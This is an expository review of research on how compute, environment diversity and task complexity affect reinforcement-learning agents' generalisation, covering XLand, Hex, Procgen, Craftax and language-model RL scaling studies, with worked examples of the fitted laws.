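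XLand has a measure of distance between goals, but a larger distance does not always mean a larger change in difficulty. Stooke and colleagues define the distance as the fraction of possible combinations of true and false relations in which one goal gives a reward and the other does not. Suppose the only relations are being near a purple sphere and being near a yellow cube, which allow four combinations. The goals "be near the sphere" and "be near both" differ in one combination, so their distance is 1/4. The goals "be near the sphere" and "be near the cube" differ in two, so their distance is 1/2. Swapping one object for another therefore counts as a larger change than adding a second requirement, although only adding the requirement makes the task harder.

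This distance also doesn't account for the world. In the gap tasks, the goal of being near an object was ordinary, and the agents failed because of the chasm. A separate measure compares the heights of the tiles in two worlds, but removing the only ramp out of a pit barely changes that measure.

Some targets are also unattainable. In the room with the blue light, an agent is right half the time on average, however much compute it has, so a plot of the compute needed to reach 90% would have no points. A researcher could plot the success rate instead and would find a flat line, but couldn't tell from the experiment whether it was flat because no agent could do better or because even the largest agent tested was too small.

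These steps support the footnote as Meulemans and colleagues wrote it, but not a general rule that within-distribution research must come first, because the condition holds for only some shifts.

### Deployment outside the distribution

Developers rarely use an agent in exactly the distribution it trained on, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that real applications may not resemble more complex versions of XLand. A within-distribution scaling law could still be useful, because a developer can often widen the training distribution until it includes the intended use. With a law relating compute to complexity, the developer could predict how much more compute this would take. Suppose that doubling the number of objects a robot arm must handle triples the compute it needs. Going from ten objects to a thousand takes about 6.6 doublings, so the arm would need roughly 1,500 times the compute.

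This defence covers only the variety that a developer can foresee and simulate. One commenter suggested representing the rest by moving trained agents to a different simulator, which would resemble the change from simulation to the real world more closely than new levels do. The authors agreed this could be useful, as long as the second simulator had compatible observations and actions and somewhat similar dynamics.

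Some failures also never show up within the distribution. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent can look better and better on new levels like those in training while still pursuing the wrong goal. The XLand agents earned reward in every feasible task of the main test set, and those results gave no sign that they would fall into a chasm. The footnote is about studying scaling, not safety, so such failures don't contradict it. But using a within-distribution curve to decide whether a larger agent is safe would be a serious mistake.

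Researchers can also run both kinds of test on the same agents. Playing all 11,746 tasks in XLand's test set once takes about 10.6 million steps, or 0.005% of the 200 billion steps used to train one agent. A similarly sized set of OOD tasks would add almost no computation. Most of the effort is the human work of designing the tasks and deciding what they measure. That may be a reason to spend more effort on the within-distribution case at first, but not to leave out OOD tests that already exist.

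### Limits on both sides

Success can also be impossible within the distribution, so if unattainable targets make OOD scaling uninformative, they should make within-distribution scaling uninformative too. An agent that must act before it can tell which environment it is in will fall short of the best policy for each environment, even with unlimited training. Finding the hidden common solution to a family of environments may require more compute than anyone has.

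Impossible tasks could also distort the proposed scaling law. Suppose the standard requires success on 95% of the test tasks. If 3% are impossible in simple games and 6% in complex ones, a capable agent can meet the standard in the simple games, but no agent can meet it in the complex ones. The required compute would appear to become infinite as complexity increased, although learning had not become harder. Researchers could prevent this by removing impossible tasks or by comparing the agent with the best policy that has the same information. Outside the distribution, they could likewise exclude choices that training leaves undetermined, so in this respect the within-distribution and out-of-distribution cases differ only in degree.

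Some OOD targets are attainable. The warm-cold agent made errors at the same rate per unit of distance when it started much further from the goal than in training. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal mid-episode, which never happened in training. On 500 tasks with simple goals and motionless co-players, the agent did almost exactly as well after the change as when it started an episode with the new goal.

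A failure in a zero-shot test can also disappear with a little more training. One hand-written task required the agent to lead another player, whose goal was to stay near it, onto a particular floor. The agent failed at first, but succeeded consistently after 100 million more steps (about 30 minutes) of training on an easy version of the task. On a selection of hand-written tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the average return from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum of 900, while agents trained only on these tasks for 100 million steps reached 9%. This suggests also measuring how much extra training an agent needs after a shift, though such training does not make the original zero-shot target attainable.

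Some shifts also have a natural scale, such as the number of objects in the world. Suppose a researcher trains three agents in worlds with up to 5, 10 and 20 objects, as the proposal would require anyway, and tests each agent at all three sizes. The agent trained on up to 5 objects is outside its training distribution at 10 and further outside at 20, and the agent trained on up to 10 is outside its distribution at 20. The three training runs would give three extrapolation results as well as the within-distribution ones.

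Studying shifts along one ordered factor would not produce a single law for all OOD generalisation, because a scale for the number of objects cannot be compared with one for new colours or new rules. But Meulemans and colleagues are also unsure whether one formula can combine their dimensions of complexity within the distribution. For these shifts, neither the lack of a distance measure nor the risk of an unattainable target is a good reason to delay studying OOD scaling.

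### Variety against repetition

The commenter who expected the restricted GPT-3 to scale normally also noted that the proposal omits a variable, the number of different problems an agent practises. For a fixed amount of training, more problems means less practice on each. The commenter wanted a law for how many more samples it takes to make up for a less diverse set of problems.

XLand's 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks come to about 59,000 steps, or 65 full episodes, per task. This single data point can't show whether a tenth as many tasks, each played ten times as often, would have produced an equally capable agent. The difference matters for OOD generalisation because adding tasks can expose features that hold in only a few of them, which adding episodes of the same tasks often cannot do.

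The main obstacle is defining diversity. A thousand mazes that differ only in wall colour offer less variety than a hundred with different layouts, so counting tasks is not enough. The commenter considered XLand's adjustable settings a step forward but thought them resource-intensive. The commenter also thought they were not very objective, because some settings matter much more than others.

As an alternative, the commenter suggested generating short random programs and training a network to predict their output. A researcher would vary the number of programs and the number of output sequences separately, then train the network further on computer code or web text. Comparing the results would show how many extra sequences make up for fewer programs. The experiment would take fewer resources than reinforcement learning and be easier to define. However, the network would only predict sequences,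 not choose actions, so the experiment would miss the problems that arise when an agent's policy determines what it sees.

The commenter also asked how performance scales with the length of a task, which XLand held fixed at 900 steps. Longer tasks give errors more time to accumulate, but they also give an agent more time to correct them. For example, a manager can later replace a bad appointee. The commenter therefore doubted that length alone would predict difficulty, and could not name an existing environment that varied only the length.

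### The case for more rule-sets

In their 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need training on many different rule-sets. By their classification, most of XLand's variety consists of new tasks under one rule-set, since its goals and layouts change while its controls and physics do not. Co-players are harder to classify because, from the agent's point of view, their behaviour is part of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues argue that more tasks under the same rules mainly improve competence under those rules, and that an agent that will face new controls, dynamics or feedback needs to practise working out unfamiliar rules.

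They express the difference through the performance V(E) that an agent reaches in environment E after a fixed number of steps of adaptation. Ordinary training on more tasks raises V(E₀) for a single rule-set E₀. Zhang and colleagues want to raise the average of V(E) over a distribution of rule-sets, and they measure the mismatch between these two aims by

average, over rule-sets E, of | V(E) − V(E₀) |

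The absolute value prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. If an agent scores 0.8 under the original rules, and 1.0 and 0.6 under two equally likely alternatives, the average difference is zero but the mismatch is 0.2.

A mismatch does not prove that training on more rule-sets would help. Some rule-sets are harder than others, so even an agent that played perfectly everywhere could have a large mismatch. The formula shows only that good performance under one set of rules need not imply good performance under others. The paper's formal argument cannot settle whether practice with many rule-sets prepares an agent for new ones, which is an empirical question.

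Zhang and colleagues largely agree that when an agent will always work under the same rules, more tasks under those rules may be enough. For such cases, they suggest training on variants of the target environment that change the layout or appearance but keep the basic interface. They also acknowledge the view that carefully designed environments or data from real platforms may be more valuable than many synthetic worlds, and they regard these approaches as compatible with their own.

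Environments written as code suit their purpose especially well because a program can reproduce an environment exactly, check its rewards and change one rule at a time. Learned world models, which generate interactive environments from a text prompt, offer more variety but are harder to control and verify. For both kinds, Zhang and colleagues recommend describing an environment's complexity by what an agent faces in it, such as the length of the shortest solution, the number of useful actions at each step and the delay before feedback. These measures would also suit the 2021 proposal better than the number of possible policies, because they can distinguish an easy environment from a hard one of the same size.

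The position paper is compatible with the advice to stay within the distribution. Testing an agent on unseen rule-sets is a within-distribution test if they come from the generator used in training, however strange each one may be to the agent. The proposal's success measure would still apply, with rule-sets added as another dimension of complexity. A website designed independently of the generator would remain outside the distribution.

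## Scaling laws measured within the training distribution

A question in the 2021 proposal was how the compute needed for good generalisation within the training distribution grows with problem complexity. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how performance grows with compute on a fixed problem, but they know much less about how the required compute changes as the problem gets harder.

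### Training levels, tasks and model size

In the earliest experiments, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues varied the number of CoinRun levels they trained agents on, then tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still overfitted somewhat with 16,000. In Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that agents could need as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap, fifty times the number in the standard protocol. Larger networks needed fewer training steps to learn and did better on unseen levels.

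DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Its agent, AdA, trained in a successor to XLand and could use its memory to improve over several attempts at a task. Scores on held-out tasks from the same task space rose with model size, and also when the pool of training tasks grew from 200 million to 25 billion.

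These experiments show that more levels and larger models help, but they do not give a formula for predicting the result of a larger training run.

### Hex and the size of the board

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) fitted such a formula to Hex, a board game whose board size can be adjusted. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves.

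Jones rated the agents by Elo, the system used for chess players. If one agent's rating is Δ points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so Jones set perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on these boards. Weak agents then have negative ratings. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of compute is approximately

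Elo = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × n − 4,400

Here n is the length of the board's side, and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications the computer performs. Setting Elo to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

log₁₀ C = (430n + 4,400) / 510

| Board | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs |
| 5×5 | 7 × 10¹² FLOPs |
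| 7×7 | 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |

Each extra row and column multiplies the required compute by about seven. Jones also fitted the formula to small boards alone, and it predicted the results on larger ones with an error that shrank rapidly as the fit included more board sizes.

The compute needed for perfect play in Hex grows much more slowly than the number of positions. Each cell is empty, black or white, so an n×n board has at most 3^(n²) arrangements. From 3×3 to 9×9, this limit rises by a factor of about 10³⁴, while the compute rises by a factor of about 10⁵. The number of possible policies, which Meulemans and colleagues used to illustrate complexity, would have been a very poor predictor of the compute needed to learn Hex.

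Jones trained and tested each agent on the same board size, so only the opponents' play could be new. Neumann and Gros later found similar relationships between compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024).

### Why the return is hard to extrapolate

Most environments in this field have one player, and the obvious measure of performance is the average return. But the return may not rise smoothly as an agent improves. In a game that gives one point per enemy and fifty for opening a door, an agent may spend most of its training learning to reach the door while its return barely changes, and then quickly gain fifty points.

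*Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) therefore replaced the return with intrinsic performance, which is the least compute with which any model in the same family can reach the agent's return. Suppose a return of 10 takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOPs and a return of 12 takes at least 10¹⁷. An agent with a return of 12 then has a hundred times the intrinsic performance of an agent with a return of 10, although its return is only 20% higher.

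Intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and the number of environment steps. Hilton and colleagues measured returns during training rather than on a separate set of test levels. They also varied the horizon of a simple image-based task, meaning how far ahead the agent's actions matter. A longer horizon changed the coefficient of the power law for the best model size but had little effect on its exponent. Because intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute, it cannot be used to forecast how well an agent will play with a given compute budget.

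*Scaling Laws for Value-Based RL* (Fu, Rybkin and Kumar, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing a target return and estimating how much data and compute an agent needs to reach it. It studies algorithms that learn the value of each action and train repeatedly on stored experience. In a typical simulated robotics task, such an algorithm uses its earliest data about 2,700 times. Developers can therefore use extra compute to train a larger network or to make more updates per environment step.

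Fu and colleagues found that the data required fell predictably as model size and the number of updates increased. For the same budget, increasing only the number of updates took 11% more data than the best combination, and increasing only model size took 26% more. They measured returns on the tasks the agents trained on, so these laws describe the resources needed to learn those tasks, not how well agents generalise to new environments.

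### Elo for a game with one player

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) adapted Elo to single-player games. They studied StarPilot, the side-scrolling shooter from Procgen, and Craftax, a game of exploration, combat and crafting in randomly generated worlds. In each game, they reserved 1,024 environments for evaluation, so their tests measure generalisation to unseen environments within the training distribution.

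They calculated the ratings as follows:

1. Every trained agent, along with a policy that acts at random, plays all the reserved environments.
2. For each pair of agents, each environment counts as one match. The agent with the higher return wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each.
3. The researchers find the set of ratings that best explains the win rates of all the pairs.
4. They shift the ratings so that the random policy has a rating of zero.

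Suppose agent A gets the higher return in 700 of the 1,024 environments, ties in 100 and loses in 224. Its win rate is (700 + 50) / 1,024, or about 73%. If these were the only two agents, A's rating would be 175 points higher than its opponent's.

This method ignores the margin of victory, so it does not matter whether a level's rewards are worth one point or fifty. It still relies on the game's designer to decide which of two returns is better.

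### The StarPilot and Craftax laws

To learn how to configure a training run of a given size, Zheng and colleagues trained agents with the A2C algorithm at small compute budgets, varying the learning rate, batch size and network width, and fitted power laws to the best settings. They then trained networks of several sizes at each of six larger budgets, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with ten random seeds per configuration.

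The total compute C equals M × D, where M is the compute used per frame and D is the number of frames. A larger network has a higher M, so it trains on fewer frames for the same total compute. In StarPilot, the best M was proportional to C^0.44. With ten times as much compute, the best network should therefore use about 2.8 times as much compute per frame and train on about 3.6 times as many frames. The exponent in Craftax was almost the same, at 0.43.

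The fitted laws for the best rating at each budget are

StarPilot: Elo = 240.97 × log₁₀ C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀ C − 1,987

For StarPilot at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, log₁₀ C is 18, so the predicted rating is 240.97 × 18 − 3,186, or about 1,151. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 241 points. By the Elo formula, an agent with 241 more points should win about 80% of its matches against the lower-rated agent.

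The researchers fitted these laws to budgets of up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, then tested them with ten and a hundred times as much compute.

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 |

An error of 80 points, as in both of the largest runs, means an agent of the predicted strength would beat the actual agent in 61% of matches instead of 50%. Similar laws for average return did much worse. In StarPilot, the return law fitted the small runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

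The largest Craftax run also reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with a previous record of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames, while the agent that set the previous record used 4 billion.

However, the last tenfold increase in compute helped less in Craftax than these errors suggest. The law predicts a gain of 224 points, but the rating rose by only 98. The gain was still only 123 when measured from the 10¹⁸-FLOP run whose model size the researchers had also predicted in advance. Ratings may be starting to rise more slowly than the law predicts, or the largest run may have used suboptimal settings. Zheng and colleagues tested only one configuration at that budget, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

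### A larger budget for a smaller model

In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks at small budgets. The larger one did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵.

They attribute this to the game's rules. On most floors of Craftax, the player must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the way down. On the first floor the way down is always open, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents therefore learned to fight first. With more training they learned to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward, and stopped fighting. An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a larger network to store both, and the smaller network had the advantage of training on more frames for the same compute.

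The agents' achievements support this account, because success in fighting fell as success in reaching the dungeon rose. The researchers connect this pattern to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They describe their explanation as a conjecture, and a different algorithm might not show the same pattern.

Zheng and colleagues left the 10¹⁴ budget out of their fits for learning rate and batch size in Craftax because of this reversal. A researcher who could run only the two smallest budgets would have concluded that networks should be smaller at larger budgets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not exist for every reinforcement learning environment.

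### Network design in Procgen

A scaling law also depends on the network's design. Most recent work on Procgen uses Impala-CNN, a 15-layer image network, and enlarges it by widening its layers. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found in *Impoola* that much of this extra size was of little use. At twice the standard width, 73% of the network's 1.44 million parameters are in the single layer that receives the processed image.

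They discovered this by accident when a programming mistake removed nearly all of that layer and the agent still played well. Their modified network, Impoola-CNN, averages each of the image network's output maps to a single number before passing it on. This reduces the total parameter count to 0.41 million at twice the standard width.

Trumpp and colleagues followed the standard 200-level protocol on all 16 games, so they tested their PPO agents within the training distribution. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than the largest Impala network with 35% fewer parameters. On the easy setting, the two designs performed similarly on the training levels, and most of the difference appeared on new levels. The gains were greatest in games where the view does not follow the player, perhaps because averaging makes a network less sensitive to where an object appears on the screen.

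A suitable assumption about position improved generalisation without more training levels, as the agent-centred view did in Charniak's gridworld. A scaling law fitted only to wider versions of Impala-CNN would not have predicted this improvement.

### Compute laws for language models

When a language model learns from automatically checked answers, each problem is a context. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance improves during this training. They held out 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so they too tested on unseen problems from the training distribution.

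Their law for the share of correct answers is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest stage of training, gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. When the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the results closely followed the curve. With B = 1.70, the model achieves 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 76% at twice that compute, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times, so going from four to ten times C_mid adds only about 7 percentage points.

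The forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the model's score was levelling off near 0.65.

The ceiling is specific to the training method. In an early version of the method, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers and using a larger model also raised it. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the training compute. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that no agent could do better on the same problems.

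The number of training problems may also affect the ceiling, but the experiment did not test this because extra compute only added more passes over the same problems. The commenter on the 2021 proposal had asked researchers to distinguish the effect of more varied problems from that of repetition.

Tan, Geng and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical problems. The larger models consistently used compute and data more efficiently.

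### Two curves that look the same

Other developers use a simpler, log-linear law, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, without a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this law with the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then trained it for another 150 steps, nearly doubling the compute.

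Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. A close fit therefore doesn't show which law will hold at larger budgets.

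The models were tested on separate benchmarks rather than on problems held out from the training set. Forecasts of their scores were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning, and the score on any single benchmark was harder to predict than the average.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, objects to how researchers compare algorithms across data budgets. Many developers of algorithms for small amounts of data assumed that the methods that perform best with abundant data would also be the strongest baselines when data is scarce. They therefore compared their algorithms with descendants of those methods and left out simpler ones.

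Korkmaz trained several algorithms on Atari games with 100,000 interactions and again with 200 million frames. The newer algorithms C51, QRDQN and IQN, which predict the whole distribution of possible returns, do well with abundant data. With 100,000 interactions, their median scores were 5% to 9% of the human level, while the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, scored 23%.

This affected published claims of progress. DrQ, an algorithm built on the dueling network, was reported to improve by 82% on a rival derived from the high-data methods. Korkmaz found that DrQ was only 11% better than the dueling network. However, the ranking also depends on whether scores are averaged by the mean or the median. By the mean, C51 scored 31% and the dueling network 29%.

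A supporting theorem shows how such reversals can arise. It uses a known result for algorithms that estimate values from d features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their worst-case regret over K episodes grows like

d√K + √d × I × K

where I measures how inaccurate the best estimate can be. A small model has few features and a large error, for example d = 10 and I = 0.1. A large model might have d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million, it gives about 326,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now ahead.

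Korkmaz concludes that performance with abundant data is not informative about performance with little data. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that the ranking of methods can reverse in the worst case. Reversals do also happen in practice. Khatri and colleagues found that training with larger batches was slower at first but reached a higher performance ceiling, and that some methods that looked better at small budgets fell behind at larger ones.

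Such reversals are compatible with scaling laws, because two smooth curves can cross. They are a good reason to compare algorithms by fitted curves instead of scores at one budget. The Atari agents trained and played in the same games, so these experiments do not show whether rankings by generalisation to new levels would also reverse.

### Compute and complexity in logical reasoning

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the 2021 request. It introduces ScaleLogic, which generates logic puzzles where a language model reads a list of facts and rules and decides which of four conclusions follows. The researchers can adjust the depth of the proof, meaning the number of steps it needs, and the kinds of logic it uses. The simplest puzzles contain only "if–then" rules. Harder versions successively add "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all".

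For each setting, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters until it answered 90% of held-out puzzles from the same generator settings correctly. The number of training steps T followed a power law in the depth D:

T = a × D^γ

The exponent γ rose from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore about doubles the training needed for "if–then" puzzles and multiplies it by about six for puzzles with every kind of rule. A power law fitted the data better than an exponential curve in all five cases.

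This is the design Meulemans and colleagues had proposed, applied to logic puzzles. The results also suggest that the dimensions of complexity interact, since the effect of extra depth depends on the logic.

The exponent depends partly on the training method. For puzzles with "if–then" and "and", it was 1.33 when the puzzles gradually became deeper during training, 1.70 when the model trained on all depths equally, and 2.36 when it trained on only the deepest. Making the puzzles four times as deep would therefore require about 6 times as much training with the first method and 26 times as much with the last. Forecasts based only on the last method would greatly overestimate how much training harder problems need.

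The law also counts training steps rather than compute, and each step probably takes more compute on deeper puzzles because the texts are longer. More importantly, a logic puzzle does not change in response to the agent's actions. The model reads everything it needs at the start and gives one answer, so it never has to explore or recover from a position its own actions created.

In Hex, the environment responds to the agent's moves, and Jones's law gives compute in FLOPs, but the law covers only one game, played on the board used in training. The two studies show that compute can grow regularly with complexity, exponentially with the side length of a Hex board and as a power of the depth of a proof. Neither law can be converted into the other, because boards and proofs have no common scale of complexity.

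The other studies hold the problem fixed or change it without measuring its complexity. StarPilot and Craftax, for instance, have similar slopes but are different games rather than two sizes of the same game. Single-player Elo would also be an awkward standard for the proposal, which requires success on almost all tasks. If every agent fails completely in the same 10% of environments, all matches there are ties, and the ratings don't show that the best agent still fails in them.

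These studies therefore only partly meet the request. Researchers can now forecast performance on unseen environments from the training distribution for some games and for mathematical problems, over perhaps one or two orders of magnitude in compute. None of the studies varied world size, the range of goals and the number of players within one family of interactive environments, as the XLand experiment would have done.

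## What carries over to environments outside the training distribution

Scaling laws for games and mathematical problems can forecast how well an agent will do on new examples from its training distribution. A developer who plans to use the agent elsewhere also needs to know whether training on more kinds of environment helps with kinds it has never encountered, and whether a good score in training predicts a good score outside it. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. This evidence is harder to interpret because a model may have read about a supposedly new environment before its reinforcement learning began.

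### From one kind of problem to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 environments by hand for language models. Each is a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the model's answers. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers. In others, it has to solve a Sudoku or find a function with a given derivative. The model starts at the easiest difficulty level in each environment, and the program adds the next level once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at its current top level.

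The researchers chose 50 environments at random for testing and took 50 problems from each. From the other 350 they formed collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing the smaller ones, and trained four models on every collection. One model had 7 billion parameters and the others had 1.5 billion. All four models became more accurate on the test environments as the training collection grew.

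A single environment can produce as many problems as training requires, so the smaller collections lacked variety, not data, and more data cannot explain this result. The experiment therefore separates the effect of variety from that of the amount of practice, as a commenter on the 2021 proposal had wanted.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The researchers repeated the training on 256 environments with problems drawn evenly from levels 0 to 20, and all four models did worse than they had with adaptive difficulty. The adaptive runs had reached at most level 12 in any environment, so the fixed range included every level they had covered. But many problems in that range were too easy or too hard for the models to learn anything from.

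Zeng and colleagues call the 50 test environments out-of-distribution. These environments are new kinds of problem, but they are a random sample from the same suite as the training environments, and the same people wrote both sets on the same principles. If each environment counts as one context, the test is therefore within-distribution.

A second experiment tested tasks less like the training environments. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already been trained with reinforcement learning for over 20,000 GPU-hours, until its progress levelled off. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average score on six public benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Training on its original problems with more than three times as much compute added only 0.49 points. The researchers had not designed the environments to resemble the benchmarks. However, the model's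 earlier training had included mathematics, programming and logic, so the new environments may have improved skills it had already learned.

### Exponents for environments, tasks and trajectories

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a formula for such gains in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to use tools and separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of trajectories (attempts at each pairing of a task with an environment). Their environments are close to what Zhang and colleagues call rule-sets. Two environments count as different only if they differ in the available tools, the structure of the state, the effects of actions or the check for success.

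The formula predicts a loss L = −ln p, where p is the success rate on the test. The loss is 0 for an agent that always succeeds and about 0.69 for one that succeeds half the time.

L = L∞ + a × E^(−α_E) + b × T^(−α_T) + c × R^(−α_R) + I

- E is the number of environments, T the number of tasks, and R the number of trajectories per pairing.
- α_E, α_T and α_R are the fitted exponents, and a, b and c are fitted constants.
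- L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.
- I is a correction for the way environments and tasks affect each other.

Doubling a quantity multiplies its term by 2 raised to the negative of its exponent. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which both have about 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B most.

| Quantity doubled | Llama exponent | Term shrinks by | Qwen exponent | Term shrinks by |
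|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.36 | 22% | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.23 | 15% | 0.26 | 16% |
| Trajectories | 0.09 | 6% | 0.11 | 7% |

With the Qwen exponents, doubling the number of environments shrinks a term as much as using about 3 times as many tasks or 13 times as many trajectories would.

The effect on the success rate depends on how much of the loss each term contributes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its test tasks, so that L is about 1.20, and L∞ is 0.10, as in the fit for Qwen3-8B. If the remaining 1.10 came entirely from a shortage of environments, doubling them would raise the success rate to 39%. If it came entirely from a shortage of tasks or of trajectories, doubling those would raise the rate to 36% or 33%, respectively. These are upper limits, since in practice all three terms contribute to the loss.

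Other measurements in the same paper fit the formula badly. Before the main experiments, He and colleagues tried several values of each quantity with Qwen3-8B to choose their settings. Going from 128 to 256 environments raised the success rate from 30.4% to 31.2%, but an exponent of 0.41 predicts about 40%. Doubling the tasks to the chosen setting added 1.1 percentage points and doubling the trajectories added 2.0, so the three quantities ranked in the reverse of the order given by the fitted exponents. Different values of the other two quantities probably don't explain the mismatch, because when the researchers cut those to a quarter of their usual values and refitted the formula, the exponent for environments fell only to 0.36.

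He et al. make a claim only about the order of the exponents, not their values. The order held in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject they tried, but the calibration figures are a reason to be cautious about both the order and the values.

### New problems or new worlds

Much of the training used mathematics problems that the model solved with a Python tool. A new environment meant a change to the tool, such as whether variables persisted between calls. The tests used new problems from standard mathematics collections and did not place the model in a new kind of setting.

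The paper's most accurate forecast also comes from this setting. He and colleagues fitted their allocation of data and compute to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They predicted that a model with 14 billion parameters, trained with four times the largest budget in the fit, would solve 51.7% of the test problems. It solved 51.3%. The forecast extrapolated to a larger model and budget, but not to an unfamiliar kind of environment.

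In the software engineering tests, agents trained on 11 code repositories had to fix faults in 12 others. The tests for everyday apps came from the AppWorld benchmark, and each task required at least one app that was missing from training. In both cases the researchers kept compute and the number of environments (64) constant, and changed only how many different repositories or apps the environments came from. Environments that came from the same repository or app were variants that differed in other ways, such as their tools or output formats.

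| Different repositories or apps | Variants of each | Success on new repositories | Success with new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% |

The table is better evidence than the exponents because it requires no formula and the tests use repositories and apps that were not in training. Success rose at every step, though for repositories the gains shrank from 4.4 points to 0.9. Each step also halved the number of variants, so the table probably understates how much adding repositories helps when nothing else changes.

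Fitting the two kinds of variety separately gives an exponent of 0.44 for different worlds and 0.28 for variants of the same world, the latter being about the same as for tasks. The 0.44 estimate is based on at most eight worlds. When He and colleagues changed only the random seed and kept the environment's rules fixed, the exponent was 0.07, lower than for repeated attempts at the same tasks. A developer who counts each seed as a new environment would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of adding seeds.

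Environments and tasks also depend on each other. With few environments, extra tasks brought almost no improvement.

He et al. estimate that generating an environment costs $4.10 and a task $0.18. In their main setting, doubling the 256 environments would cost about $1,050 and doubling the 10,240 tasks about $1,840, so adding environments would be the better use of money if the fitted order is right. New worlds cost more because someone has to find a repository and get its tests to run. The researchers estimate that a new world is the best use of money until it costs about $40, but they think a repository with working tests plausibly costs more than that.

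### A fixed number of problems, spread more widely

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training environments while keeping the number of problems at 20,000. One version of the Qwen3-8B model trained in a single environment, where it wrote functions to match examples. Another trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments: writing functions to match examples, predicting a function's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and finding a valid input that would make a program fail a test.

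The second model did better on two sets of mathematics problems, although neither model's reinforcement learning included mathematics. On programming problems, it was slightly less likely to find a correct solution on the first attempt but more likely to find one in ten attempts.

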